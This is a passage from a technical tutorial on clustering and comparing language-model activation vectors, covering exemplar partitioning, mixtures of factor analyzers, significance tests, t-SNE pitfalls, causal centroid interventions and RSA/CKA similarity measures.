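The same percentile can give a different number of regions elsewhere. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of the model, p = 1 gave only 5,796 regions.

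Construction stops when a full batch of text produces no new exemplar. For these dictionaries, a batch was 128 passages of 128 tokens, or 16,384 vectors. This rule can miss rare states. Suppose one vector in 16,384 falls outside every existing region. A batch of independent vectors would still contain none of these 37% of the time, and construction would stop. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so the chance of missing a rare state is higher if it tends to occur several times in one passage and not at all in most others. Rumbelow did not tune the batch length and notes that later inputs could still create new regions.

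The data determine the number of regions, so that number can be informative. Rumbelow set the threshold on general text with p = 8, then built separate dictionaries for three kinds of input. At layer 12, chat filled 73 regions, maths problems 62 and program code 42. This suggests that code occupies a smaller part of the layer's activation space. But batches of shorter texts contain fewer tokens, which makes the stopping rule easier to meet early, and this may explain part of the difference.

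#### Why the order matters

Leader clustering can give different results for the same vectors in a different order. Take the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with a threshold of 1.2:

- **Order 0, 1, 2.** The point 0 becomes an exemplar. The point 1 is within 1.2 of it and joins. The point 2 is too far from 0, so it becomes a second exemplar. The result is two regions.
- **Order 1, 0, 2.** The point 1 becomes an exemplar, and both 0 and 2 are within 1.2 of it. The result is one region.

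Two members can also be further apart than the threshold, as 0 and 2 are in the one-region result, because the threshold limits only the distance from a member to its exemplar.

When there are thousands of regions, reshuffling the stream changes the exemplars and moves the boundaries between regions. Rumbelow's stability score, which the next section covers, helps predict which regions will reappear.

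#### What the threshold assumes

Exemplar partitioning allows clusters to have different numbers of members, but gives them all the same maximum radius while it builds them. In the earlier example with points from 0 to 10 and a stray point at 14, a threshold of 3.5 always leaves 14 by itself, because its nearest neighbour is 4 away, and always splits the other eleven points into two or three regions. A rare state can therefore get its own region if it is far enough from the others, and a widely spread state will occupy several regions even if it has no gaps.

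Once the clusters are formed, the method assigns any new vector to its nearest exemplar, however far away it is. For an unusual input, the assigned region may be uninformative, so a researcher should check the input's distance from the exemplar before interpreting the assignment.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

The methods described so far assign each vector to a cluster and discard the differences between vectors in the same cluster, such as the plural that sets *cats* apart from *dog* in the table of five words. A mixture of factor analyzers keeps this information by describing each vector by both the region it belongs to and its position within that region.

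Shafran and colleagues model a vector x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the centre of the region. The columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which vectors in that region tend to vary, and z is a short list of numbers giving the amount of each. Shafran and colleagues used ten directions per region for their main maps. The last term, ε, is random noise that is independent in each coordinate. For the words, μₖ could stand for animals and one column of Wₖ for the change from singular to plural.

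The model assumes that z and ε follow normal distributions. Each region is then a cloud whose spread is given by the covariance matrix

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is the covariance of the noise and is the same for all regions. The cloud can be long in some directions and thin in others, and its orientation can differ from one region to the next. K-means has no way to represent this.

#### Soft assignment

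A vector near the edge of two clouds could plausibly belong to either. The model gives it a share in each region, called a responsibility:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

Here N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) is the density of region k's cloud at x, and πₖ is the region's weight in the mixture. For each x, the responsibilities of all regions add up to 1.

Suppose two equally weighted regions have their centres at (0, 0) and (6, 0). The first has a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the second has these variances swapped. The point (4, 0) is closer to the second centre, so k-means would assign it there. But measured by each region's horizontal spread, the point is about 1.3 standard deviations from the first centre and 2 from the second. A Gaussian mixture model therefore gives the first region a responsibility of 0.77 for the point and the second 0.23.

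#### The offset within a region

The model then estimates z for the region:

ẑ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

In the example, suppose the first region has a single direction, W = (3, 0), and noise with variance 1 in both coordinates, which gives the variances of 10 and 1. The estimate ẑ for (4, 0) is (3 × 4)/(1 + 9) = 1.2. The offset Wẑ is (3.6, 0), and the remaining 0.4 counts as noise.

The offset as a whole is meaningful, but the individual columns of Wₖ are not unique. Rotating them among themselves leaves Cₖ unchanged, so every rotated set fits the data equally well. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the subspace that the columns span rather than any single column.

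The offsets account for much of the variation that k-means can capture only by adding clusters. In all four layers that Shafran and colleagues tested, a mixture with 1,000 regions reconstructed activation vectors at least as accurately as k-means with 32,000 clusters. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean squared error was 1.098 for the mixture and 1.104 for k-means. Each region of the mixture has ten directions as well as a centre, so comparing the counts alone somewhat overstates the mixture's advantage.

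Training adjusts the centres, directions, noise and weights by gradient descent to make the observed vectors as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues started from k-means centroids computed on a sample of four million vectors. When they started from random centres instead, training often ended in poor solutions. The final map may therefore keep some of k-means' bias towards round, similarly sized clusters, even though the model allows long and uneven regions.

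#### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million vectors from the Pile for each mixture. To describe the regions, they sampled some from each mixture and gave a language model 25 typical contexts for each sampled region. The model labelled a region narrow if its contexts shared a specific word or pattern, and broad if they shared a theme.

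One broad region in Llama covered film and television genres. Moving the model's activity towards the region's centre made words such as *thriller*, *horror* and *sitcom* more likely. Moving along individual directions within the region favoured more specific groups: fantasy and adventure, television series, or detective and spy stories. A narrow region centred on the word *National*, and its directions separated uses such as the National Register, sports leagues, and committees or congresses.

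Gemma's regions narrowed much more than Llama's as their number grew. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture, such as how the models normalise their activations, may partly explain this. So the same number of regions can group inputs by word in one model and by topic in another.

Directions within broad regions more often followed meaning, and those within narrow regions more often followed grammar or form. With more regions, a larger share of the directions followed meaning. The labels for directions are less reliable than the labels for regions. Three people who classified a sample of regions as broad or narrow agreed perfectly with one another and with the language model. For directions, average agreement between people was only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the language model and the people was somewhat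 higher, at 0.44.

A theme can also extend over several regions. In Llama, some neighbouring regions covered happiness, surprise and other emotions. To see how common this was, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000 and found the three nearest centres to each. They used a language model to judge which neighbours shared the region's theme. It found at least one for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%.

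By these figures, about 39% of all the neighbours shared a theme with the region they were next to. Random pairs of regions would probably share a theme far less often, because a large collection of text contains many themes, but Shafran and colleagues don't report a baseline for random pairs. However, 39% of the regions had no neighbour with the same theme. A researcher who wants to find everything the layer represents about emotions should look beyond a single region, but can't assume that all nearby regions relate to emotions.

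### Choosing the resolution

Minimizing the error J is not a useful way to choose the number of clusters, because adding clusters can always reduce it. With one cluster per vector, J is zero and the clustering is useless. When Shafran and colleagues ran k-means at layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, the error fell from 1.530 with 1,000 clusters to 1.265 with 8,000 and 1.104 with 32,000.

A common alternative is to look for the point where extra clusters stop reducing J much. For the six points, J is 76 with one cluster, 9.33 with two and 6.67 with three, so two is the obvious choice. The Gemma errors show diminishing returns without a sharp bend. They can help limit the work a map requires, but they don't indicate a true number of groups.

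Some algorithms set the number of clusters automatically. *K*-Means* (2025), for example, presents a parameter-free version of k-means. Any such algorithm still needs a built-in rule for judging which clustering is better, and that rule may not fit the researcher's question. Exemplar partitioning also leaves a choice to the researcher, who has to set p.

In a small experiment, Rumbelow shows that the right number of clusters depends on what one wants to find. The inputs were 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each with a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. The three colours gave six possible ordered pairs. Rumbelow clustered the last-token vectors at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at several thresholds and compared the regions with two sets of labels, using the adjusted Rand index to score the agreement.

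| Regions | Match with final colour | Match with ordered colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.821 |
| 7 | 0.558 | 0.988 |
| 9 | 0.529 | 0.952 |
| 29 | 0.213 | 0.463 |

Three regions match the final colour perfectly, and seven separate the ordered pairs almost perfectly. Neither grouping is more correct, because both are present in the same vectors. At 29 regions, the clusters are too fine for either set of labels.

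No resolution in the table groups the prompts by their first colour alone. Rumbelow explains this by treating an activation vector as a weighted sum of features. Coarse regions group vectors that share their strongest feature. Finer regions split these groups by weaker features, but they don't bring together vectors that share only a weak one.

The number of regions can also grow very quickly. Suppose a layer represents 12 colours, 2 languages and 5 grammatical roles. Colour is represented most strongly and grammatical role most weakly. Separating every combination takes 120 regions, although there are only 19 properties. Each grammatical role is split across 24 regions, one for each colour in each language. A finer clustering makes the role visible as a difference between neighbouring regions, but never as a single cluster.

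Researchers often decide how finely to divide the inputs by whether people can interpret the resulting clusters. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), a study of an older Google language model, used 1,000 clusters per layer to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. This is a sensible way to produce clusters that a person can label, but it means the number of clusters depends partly on what people can read and only partly on how the network organizes its inputs.

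The best number of clusters also depends on how they will be used. When Rumbelow used the mean of a single region to detect each of 500 concepts, 5,796 regions worked slightly better than 18,674 and clearly better than 226. For a different task at another layer, a classifier that could use all the regions at once kept improving as their number rose to 20,295, the largest tested. A person who has to read every cluster would want far fewer.

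It is therefore better to build clusterings at several resolutions than to rely on one. A grouping that persists over a wide range of resolutions is less likely to be an accident of the setting, and researchers should report the resolution when a grouping appears at only one. A recursive or agglomerative tree makes resolutions easy to compare because each fine cluster sits inside a coarser one. With separate runs of k-means or exemplar partitioning, a fine cluster can be split across several coarser ones.

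The amount of data also sets an upper limit on the number of regions. At one layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma model, Rumbelow's 2,352 harmful and harmless prompts fell into 162 regions, or about 15 prompts each. With 1,000 regions, each would have held two or three prompts, too few to tell a shared property from a coincidence.

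## Testing whether a cluster is real and whether the model uses it

A clustering algorithm can divide any set of activation vectors, so the division alone is no evidence that the network distinguishes the clusters. The first tests, which require the least work, check whether the vectors form groups at all and whether a second run produces the same groups. The next test is whether a reader can tell what the members of a cluster share. Testing whether the model uses the grouping requires intervening on the running network.

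### Clusters in structureless data

K-means returns k clusters from any data with at least k different points. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, warn that clustering algorithms will produce any number of clusters one asks for, and that the results can easily be spurious. A large drop in the error J is no safeguard. For vectors from a single normal cloud, which contains no groups, they derive the share of J that the best division into two clusters removes:

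(2/π) · λ₁ / Σλᵢ

Here λ₁ is the variance along the cloud's longest axis and Σλᵢ is the total variance. If all the variance lies along one line, two clusters remove 64% of J. If a rogue dimension accounts for 80% of a layer's variance, they remove 51%, even though the cloud has no distinct clusters.

The silhouette score, a common measure of cluster quality, has the same weakness. For one input, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

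(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the average over all inputs runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight clusters far apart. Points spaced evenly along a line have no gap anywhere, yet cutting the line in the middle gives an average silhouette of about 0.63.

A score therefore needs a null baseline. SigClust, a procedure that Huang and colleagues improve, supplies one for a division into two clusters. It computes the cluster index, which is the variation within the two clusters divided by the total variation. It then estimates how widely the vectors spread along each of their main axes, and generates many artificial datasets of the same size from a single normal distribution with those spreads. K-means divides each artificial dataset in two. If hardly any of them has an index as low as the real data's, a single normal distribution explains the data poorly.

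The spreads are hard to estimate when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues with 50 vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the sample estimates of the largest spreads were much too high. The same problem arises when clustering 300 prompts in 2,304 dimensions, but not when clustering a million tokens. *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) describes a variant for high-dimensional data that first reduces the vectors to a few dimensions.

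A positive result may not mean that the data form separate clusters, because, as *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) explains, SigClust is strictly a test of whether the data are normal. The evenly spaced points have an index of 0.25, lower than the 0.36 for a normal distribution along a line, so with enough points SigClust would report clusters even though there is no gap.

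*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends the test to the branches of a tree, again comparing each one with a single normal cloud. With recursive k-means, the test may miss poor splits like the one among the Qwen tree's verbs, because k-means cuts clusters off with flat boundaries, and a piece of a normal cloud isn't normal. If k-means cuts a normal distribution in half, each half has an index of about 0.32, so the test would tend to approve a further split that separates nothing.

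*Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) offers a baseline that suits activation vectors better than a normal distribution does. The method clusters samples from a smooth distribution that has a single peak but otherwise follows the data, then compares the variation within those clusters to the variation within the clusters in the real data. With a million vectors, even a trivial difference from either baseline will be statistically significant, so the size of the difference is more informative than the p-value.

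Another check is to run an algorithm that can leave inputs out. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it reasoned through a small maze described in text. They averaged the layer-15 vectors over each sentence of its reasoning and clustered 25,000 of these averages. K-means put every sentence into one of 12 clusters. HDBSCAN, which forms clusters only where points are dense, labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise.

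Okcu and colleagues used the k-means clusters because they needed to assign every sentence to a cluster. This is a reasonable way to divide a continuous space, but it is little evidence that the model has 12 distinct kinds of reasoning state.

### Reading t-SNE plots

Researchers often judge clusters by eye from a two-dimensional plot. A popular tool for making one is t-SNE, which converts the distance d between each pair of inputs into a similarity:

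p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all inputs except i. The width σᵢ adapts to how crowded the space around i is, and a setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. t-SNE then moves points in the plane until the similarities between them match these values as closely as it can.

In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that with suitable settings t-SNE pulls each well-separated cluster in the data into a small ball. This is a reason to trust t-SNE plots, but the proof assumes that the data are clustered, which is what an analyst looking at a plot wants to find out. Linderman and Steinerberger also show that the early phase of t-SNE can behave like spectral clustering, another grouping algorithm, and warn against treating agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

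Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that one can't infer from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data are clustered. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in t-SNE's similarity formula by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). These factors cancel, so the similarities and the plots that t-SNE can produce stay the same.

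Suppose there are two clusters, with a distance of 1 between any two inputs in the same cluster and 2 between inputs in different clusters. The silhouette is 0.5. If we add 99 to every squared distance, the squares 1 and 4 become 100 and 103, the distances become 10 and about 10.15, and the silhouette falls to 0.015. All the inputs are now almost equally far apart, but t-SNE can still produce the same plots as before.

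One way to produce such data is to give each input its own extra dimension, in which every other input is zero. If each input's value in its own dimension is the same size, this adds the same amount to the squared distance between any two inputs. A layer that stores a lot of detail specific to each input could have a similar effect.

Any clustered dataset has impostors, which are datasets with the same t-SNE outputs at every perplexity but a silhouette arbitrarily close to zero. Bergam and colleagues built one from genetic measurements of 2,638 cells. The t-SNE plots of the real data and the impostor were hard to tell apart, but a matrix of the distances before t-SNE and a tree built with Ward's criterion both showed that the impostor's clusters were much less separate. The impostor preserved the order of the distances, so each cell kept the same nearest neighbours. In this example, t-SNE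 showed groupings that were present in the data but hid how slight they were.

They also took 200 equidistant points and made carefully chosen changes of about 1% to the squared distances. Different changes produced strikingly different plots, some with clear clusters. Points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant, so the result is relevant to activation vectors.

t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two normal clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clouds. They then added a single point at the overall mean, and the visible clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions the points are far from each other, and the mean is closer to most of them than any other point is. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the dataset and took over much of the similarity that had held each cluster together.

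A language model's vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles showed similar effects. Adding 220 points between the clusters could halve the plot's silhouette score for the articles' topics. UMAP, the main alternative to t-SNE, was less sensitive to a single added point, but it also produced similar-looking clusters for the cell data and their impostor.

It is safer to cluster the activation vectors in their original space and use a plot only to display the result. A matrix of the original distances, with the inputs sorted by cluster, shows how much larger the distances between clusters are than those within them. Running the same clustering on a null baseline shows how much of that difference the algorithm would create on its own.

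### Whether the same clusters come back

A researcher can rerun k-means from new starting centroids or on a different sample of text, then compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. Exemplar partitioning needs this check even when the vectors are the same, because their order determines which become exemplars.

To measure the effect, Rumbelow built five dictionaries at each of three resolutions for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a different order of text each time. An algorithm then matched the regions of each pair of dictionaries one to one to maximize the cosine similarities between the means of matched regions. A region's stability is its average similarity to its matches in the other four dictionaries.

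Rumbelow also proposes a score that predicts this stability from a single dictionary:

D = log₁₀(n c²)

Here n is the number of members in the region and c is their coherence, the length of the average of their centred and rescaled vectors. Coherence is 1 if all the members point in the same direction and falls as they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has a D of 2.4, while one with 20 members and a coherence of 0.9 has a D of 1.2. The idea is that an average over many similar vectors should change little when the region's membership changes slightly.

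The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68 at all three resolutions. Member count accounts for most of this, since its logarithm alone gave correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. The average cosine similarity between partners was 0.80 to 0.83 in the fifth of regions with the highest D, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 in the lowest fifth. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so even the more stable regions differ somewhat from their partners.

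Regions whose exemplars lay closer to the mean of their members tended to be slightly less stable. Rumbelow's explanation is that in an evenly filled part of activation space, almost any exemplar is typical of its surroundings, but the boundaries around it are arbitrary.

D is useful for deciding which regions to examine first. Rumbelow suggests setting the low-scoring ones aside, but a researcher looking for unusual behaviour would then discard the most interesting regions, because rare states have few members and therefore tend to score low. For that purpose, a better test is to build a second dictionary and check whether a particular region reappears.

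Stability doesn't make up for a failed existence test. If the vectors form one long cloud, k-means with two clusters will cut it across the middle every time, even though there is no gap there.

### Telling real clusters from decoys

Once a cluster has passed these checks, the next step is to test whether its members share anything a reader can recognise. Reading a few examples and thinking of a label is a weak test, because people can find a common theme in almost any collection. A better test is to ask a reader to tell a real cluster from a fake one without knowing which is which.

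The developer of the Qwen tree described earlier ran such a test, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reader. Each trial used two sets of 20 short text passages, each with one token highlighted. One set came from a single cluster, while the decoy set had one passage from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini had to pick the real set, so guessing would be right half the time. The developer ran 500 trials for each of the tree's six levels, which range from 64 to 2,048 clusters, and another 500 for a 65,536-feature SAE trained on the same layer.

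Gemini picked the real cluster about 97% of the time and the real SAE feature about 79% of the time. With 500 trials, the margin of error is under four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Gemini's accuracy on clusters was almost as high with 64 clusters as with 2,048. This is surprising because one would expect narrow categories to be easier to recognise than broad ones.

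The developer points out that the comparison selected passages much more strictly for clusters than for SAE features. It used the 20 passages closest to each cluster's centroid and the 20 that activated each SAE feature most strongly. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates on average, so its 20 passages were the top 0.01%. The SAE had far more features and a smaller sample of activations, which left about 39 candidates per feature, so the top 20 were about half of them. Many of these would be weak activations, which are often hard to interpret.

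Using smaller clusters doesn't remove the problem. Dividing the same pool of candidates among 2,048 clusters leaves about 5,000 in each, so the top 20 are still the best 0.4%. Giving each SAE feature as many candidates as the 64 clusters had would take about 4,000 times as many activations. It would be easier to draw the passages at random from all the members of a cluster and all the activations of a feature. Until someone does this, the result supports only the narrower claim that the passages closest to a centroid have something recognisable in common. It doesn't show that typical members do, or that clusters are easier to read than SAE features.

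The decoys also make the test easy because their highlighted words vary. With one of the tree's *in* clusters, anyone could easily tell 20 highlighted uses of *in* from 20 assorted words. A method that grouped tokens by spelling, without using a network, could score almost perfectly. Decoys with the same highlighted word would test whether the clusters capture anything beyond spelling.

The harmful and harmless requests mentioned earlier came from different datasets, which could differ in vocabulary, so Rumbelow needed to check how well surface wording alone could separate them. At the layers that separated them best, 99% of the harmful requests in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, and all of them in the Llama model, fell in regions that contained no harmless ones. Rumbelow then ran k-means, with about the same number of clusters, on TF-IDF vectors, which record the words and word pairs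 in each request and give more weight to rare ones. Only 27% of the harmful requests fell in clusters that contained no harmless ones.

Small regions could also be pure by chance. Rumbelow checked this in the models before instruction tuning, where the separation was much weaker. Shuffling the harmful and harmless labels without changing the regions reduced the share of requests in purely harmful regions to almost zero.

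A cluster that fails a readability test can still be useful. Okcu and colleagues compared their 12 clusters with labels for each sentence's function, such as reading the maze or working out a move. The normalised mutual information was 0.131, on a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones, so they refer to the clusters by number in their measurements. The clusters still carried information about the model's decisions.

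### Predicting an output and changing it

A cluster is predictive if knowing that an input belongs to it makes the model's output easier to guess. It is causal if moving an activation vector into or out of the cluster's region changes the output. A predictive cluster isn't necessarily causal, because the cluster and the output may both depend on something else. For example, a cluster of sentences from late in a chain of reasoning would predict that the model has settled on an answer, even if the model never used the property that defines the cluster.

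Okcu and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the clusters track decisions only because of where sentences fall in the reasoning. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, which showed when its preferred move stopped changing. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences where this happened, but only 5.9% of sentences from similar positions in the same decisions. Four clusters were also more common at sentences where the preferred move changed, whether for better or worse. So position in the reasoning doesn't fully explain why the clusters track decisions.

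They edited vectors from which they could predict how settled the model's choice was, but did not intervene on the clusters. The vectors came from up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, and a random direction of the same size did equally well. Replacing the whole set of vectors with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

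Changing the text had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence in favour of the model's second choice, the model usually switched to it, including in 62.5% of cases where it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%. The model may still use the information in the vectors, even though editing them had a weak effect. Okcu and colleagues say only that the edits they tried don't control the move reliably. Later tokens can also depend on earlier parts of the reasoning, which these edits left unchanged.

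Other work also finds that good prediction often does not bring control. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines clusters of SAE features instead of inputs, and reports that passive prediction and steering agreed for only one cluster. That cluster's six features appear to distinguish grammatical persons, such as *I* and *you*. Rumbelow found that exemplar regions related to refusal were most clearly separated at different layers from those where an intervention had the strongest effect.

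Similar outputs don't guarantee similar processing either. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled many continuations of the same prompt and described each one both by its meaning and by which internal features contributed to it. K-means clusters that were well separated by meaning could be poorly separated by mechanism, and vice versa. A label that accurately describes the meaning of a cluster's continuations may therefore reveal little about how the model produced them.

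### Replacing a vector with a centroid

The most direct causal test of a cluster is to replace an input's activation vector with the centroid of a different cluster and run the rest of the model. If the model then behaves as it does for members of the other cluster, the centroid contains information that later layers use.

The developer of the Qwen tree did this at the last token of a prompt. The replacement for a vector x was

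x′ = μ + ‖x − μ‖ · c / ‖c‖

where μ is the mean of all the vectors and c is the chosen centroid, measured from that mean. The new vector points from the mean towards the centroid but is as far from the mean as the original was. This matters because the tree's clusters were based on direction alone, and a vector of unusual length could disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. The replacement was made once, and the tokens generated afterwards could draw on it through attention.

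In one example, the prompt was code ending in "import java", and the model normally continued with the name of a standard Java package. When the replacement came from a cluster of the token *org* in similar import lines, the model continued with a package whose name begins with *org*. In the other example, the prompt stopped mid-sentence after *was*. When the replacement was the centroid of a cluster of sentence-ending full stops, the model began a new sentence with a capital letter.

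These results show that a centroid can replace a real activation vector well enough to redirect the model. Two examples are too few to show how often this works. A fair test would cover many clusters and prompts chosen in advance and include controls, such as a vector in a random direction at the same distance from the mean and the centroid of an unrelated cluster. Without these controls, we can't tell whether the effect depends on the particular centroid or comes from removing the original vector.

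Researchers can also give too much credit to the property that a cluster is labeled with. The *org* centroid contains everything that the members of its cluster have in common, including that they occur in import lines. The experiment shows that the centroid as a whole affects the output, but not which part of it is responsible.

Shafran and colleagues use a gentler version that moves a vector only part of the way to a region's centre:

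x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

An α of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and an α of 1 replaces it with the centre. Shafran and colleagues tested 250 centres from each of their mixtures on the prompt "I think that". A language model judged whether the continuations were fluent and matched a description based on typical members of the region. This is a stronger test of the labels, because a description of the inputs has to predict a change in the output. For each centre, they tried 15 values of α and reported the best result, so the scores measure a centre's effect at a well-chosen strength.

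Replacing a vector with the centroid of its own cluster is also useful, because it tests whether the model uses the differences that the clustering ignored. In the table of five words, *dog* is (4, 0) and *cats* is (5, 1), so their centroid is (4.5, 0.5). A later layer could still recognise an animal from the centroid. But the ReLU calculation that gave 0 for *dog* and 1 for *cats* now gives 0.5 for both, so the model can no longer choose between "barks" and "bark".

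Rumbelow ran a similar test with 203 regions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The test replaced each activation vector with the centre of the whole dataset plus a step in the direction of the closest region mean, with the step's length fitted to the original vector. Two scores measured how well this preserved the model's predictions, where 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as setting the vector to zero. The scores were 0.52 and 0.54 with region means, and 0.46 and 0.47 with exemplars instead. So even coarse regions preserve a substantial part of the information the model uses for its predictions, but a lot of that information lies in differences between members of the same region.

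When Shafran and colleagues restricted their edits to region centres, they could still control facts such as a city's continent about as well as before, but their accuracy at controlling which multiple-choice answer Gemma-2-2B picked fell from 80% to 39%.

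## Comparing the similarity structure of two layers or two models

After clustering one layer, a researcher may want to know whether another layer or model organises the same inputs in a similar way. Comparing the activation vectors directly doesn't work, because neuron 1 in one network generally doesn't correspond to neuron 1 in another, and the networks may have different numbers of neurons. Clusters can be compared, but the result depends on the clustering algorithm and its resolution as well as on the networks. A more direct approach is to skip the clustering and compare how close the inputs are to one another in each layer or model.

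### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with models. The researcher gives both systems the same inputs, builds a table for each system of the distances between its representations of every pair of inputs, and correlates the two tables. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines RSA with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the distances rank by size.

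Suppose three invented networks process the words *dog*, *cats*, *van* and *trucks*. Network A has one neuron, with activity 0, 1, 7 and 9 for the four words. Network B has two neurons, and its vectors are (30, 40), (21, 28), (3, 4) and (0, 0). Network C has one neuron, with activity 0, 7, 1 and 9. Four inputs form six pairs:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
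| dog, cats | 1 | 15 | 7 |
| van, trucks | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| cats, van | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| dog, van | 7 | 45 | 1 |
| cats, trucks | 8 | 35 | 2 |
| dog, trucks | 9 | 50 | 9 |

The pairs' distance ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in A and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6 in B. With six pairs and no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − Σδ²/35, where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 4 for A and B, which gives a correlation of 0.89, and to 36 for A and C, which gives −0.03. A and B both separate animals from vehicles, while C separates singular words from plural ones.

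The same calculation works for two layers of one network, or for one layer before and after fine-tuning. With 1,000 inputs, each table has 499,500 distances. These aren't independent, because each input contributes to 999 of them, so the usual p-value for a correlation would be far too small.

### CKA and neighbour overlap

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from dot products instead of distances. Let X be the table of activation vectors from the first system, with one row per input, and Y the table from the second. After subtracting the mean vector from the rows of each table,

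CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY compares a neuron in the first system with a neuron in the second, and is large if the two rise and fall together across the inputs. CKA can also be computed from pairs of inputs. One makes a table of the dot products between all the centred vectors in each system, then takes the cosine similarity of the two tables. This gives the same number, which runs from 0 to 1.

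When each system has a single neuron, linear CKA is just the squared correlation between the two neurons. For the invented networks it is 0.96 between A and B and 0.15 between A and C. (B has two neurons, but they always keep the same proportion, so they act as one.)

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap asks only which inputs are close. For each input i, one finds its k nearest neighbours in each system, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and counts how many they have in common:

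overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 1, A and B have an overlap of 1, because *dog* and *cats* are each other's nearest neighbours in both, and so are *van* and *trucks*. A and C have an overlap of 0.

### Changes that leave the scores alone

The three measures differ in which changes to a system's vectors affect the score. The table assumes Euclidean distance for RSA and neighbour overlap.

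| Change to one system | RSA | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the whole space | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Adding the same vector to every input | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying every vector by the same positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Changing the distances but keeping their order | No effect | Can change | No effect |
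| Stretching the space in one direction | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Other distances change the RSA column. With cosine distance, adding the same vector to every input can change the score, as explained earlier for the shared offset. Correlation distance, which is common in neuroscience, subtracts each vector's average across neurons, and a rotation can change that average. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes RSA as sensitive to rotation, which is true with correlation distance but not with cosine or Euclidean distance.

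The last row of the table matters most in practice, because a network can stretch its activation space without changing what it computes. If a layer contains four exact copies of a neuron instead of one, distances double along that neuron's axis. The next layer can compensate by giving each copy a quarter of the original weight. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) shows that such duplicates can make the RSA tables of two networks arbitrarily different even if the networks have the same set of distinct neurons.

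Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this problem because its result stays the same under any invertible linear transformation, including stretching. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how strongly a layer represents each direction.

### What unrelated systems score

Two tables of random numbers can have a CKA of 0.5, so that score alone doesn't show that two layers are similar. Suppose X and Y are independent, and each has d neurons with a variance of 1, measured on n inputs. The sample covariance between a neuron in X and one in Y is zero on average, but its average square is 1/(n − 1). CKA squares all d² covariances before adding them, so positive and negative values can't cancel out, and the numerator is about d²/(n − 1), as Gröger and colleagues prove.

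The denominator compares each system with itself. Here the d neurons each contribute a variance of about 1, and the roughly d² covariances between different neurons contribute another d²/(n − 1). With r = d/(n − 1), the score is therefore

CKA ≈ (d²/(n − 1)) / (d + d²/(n − 1)) = r / (1 + r)

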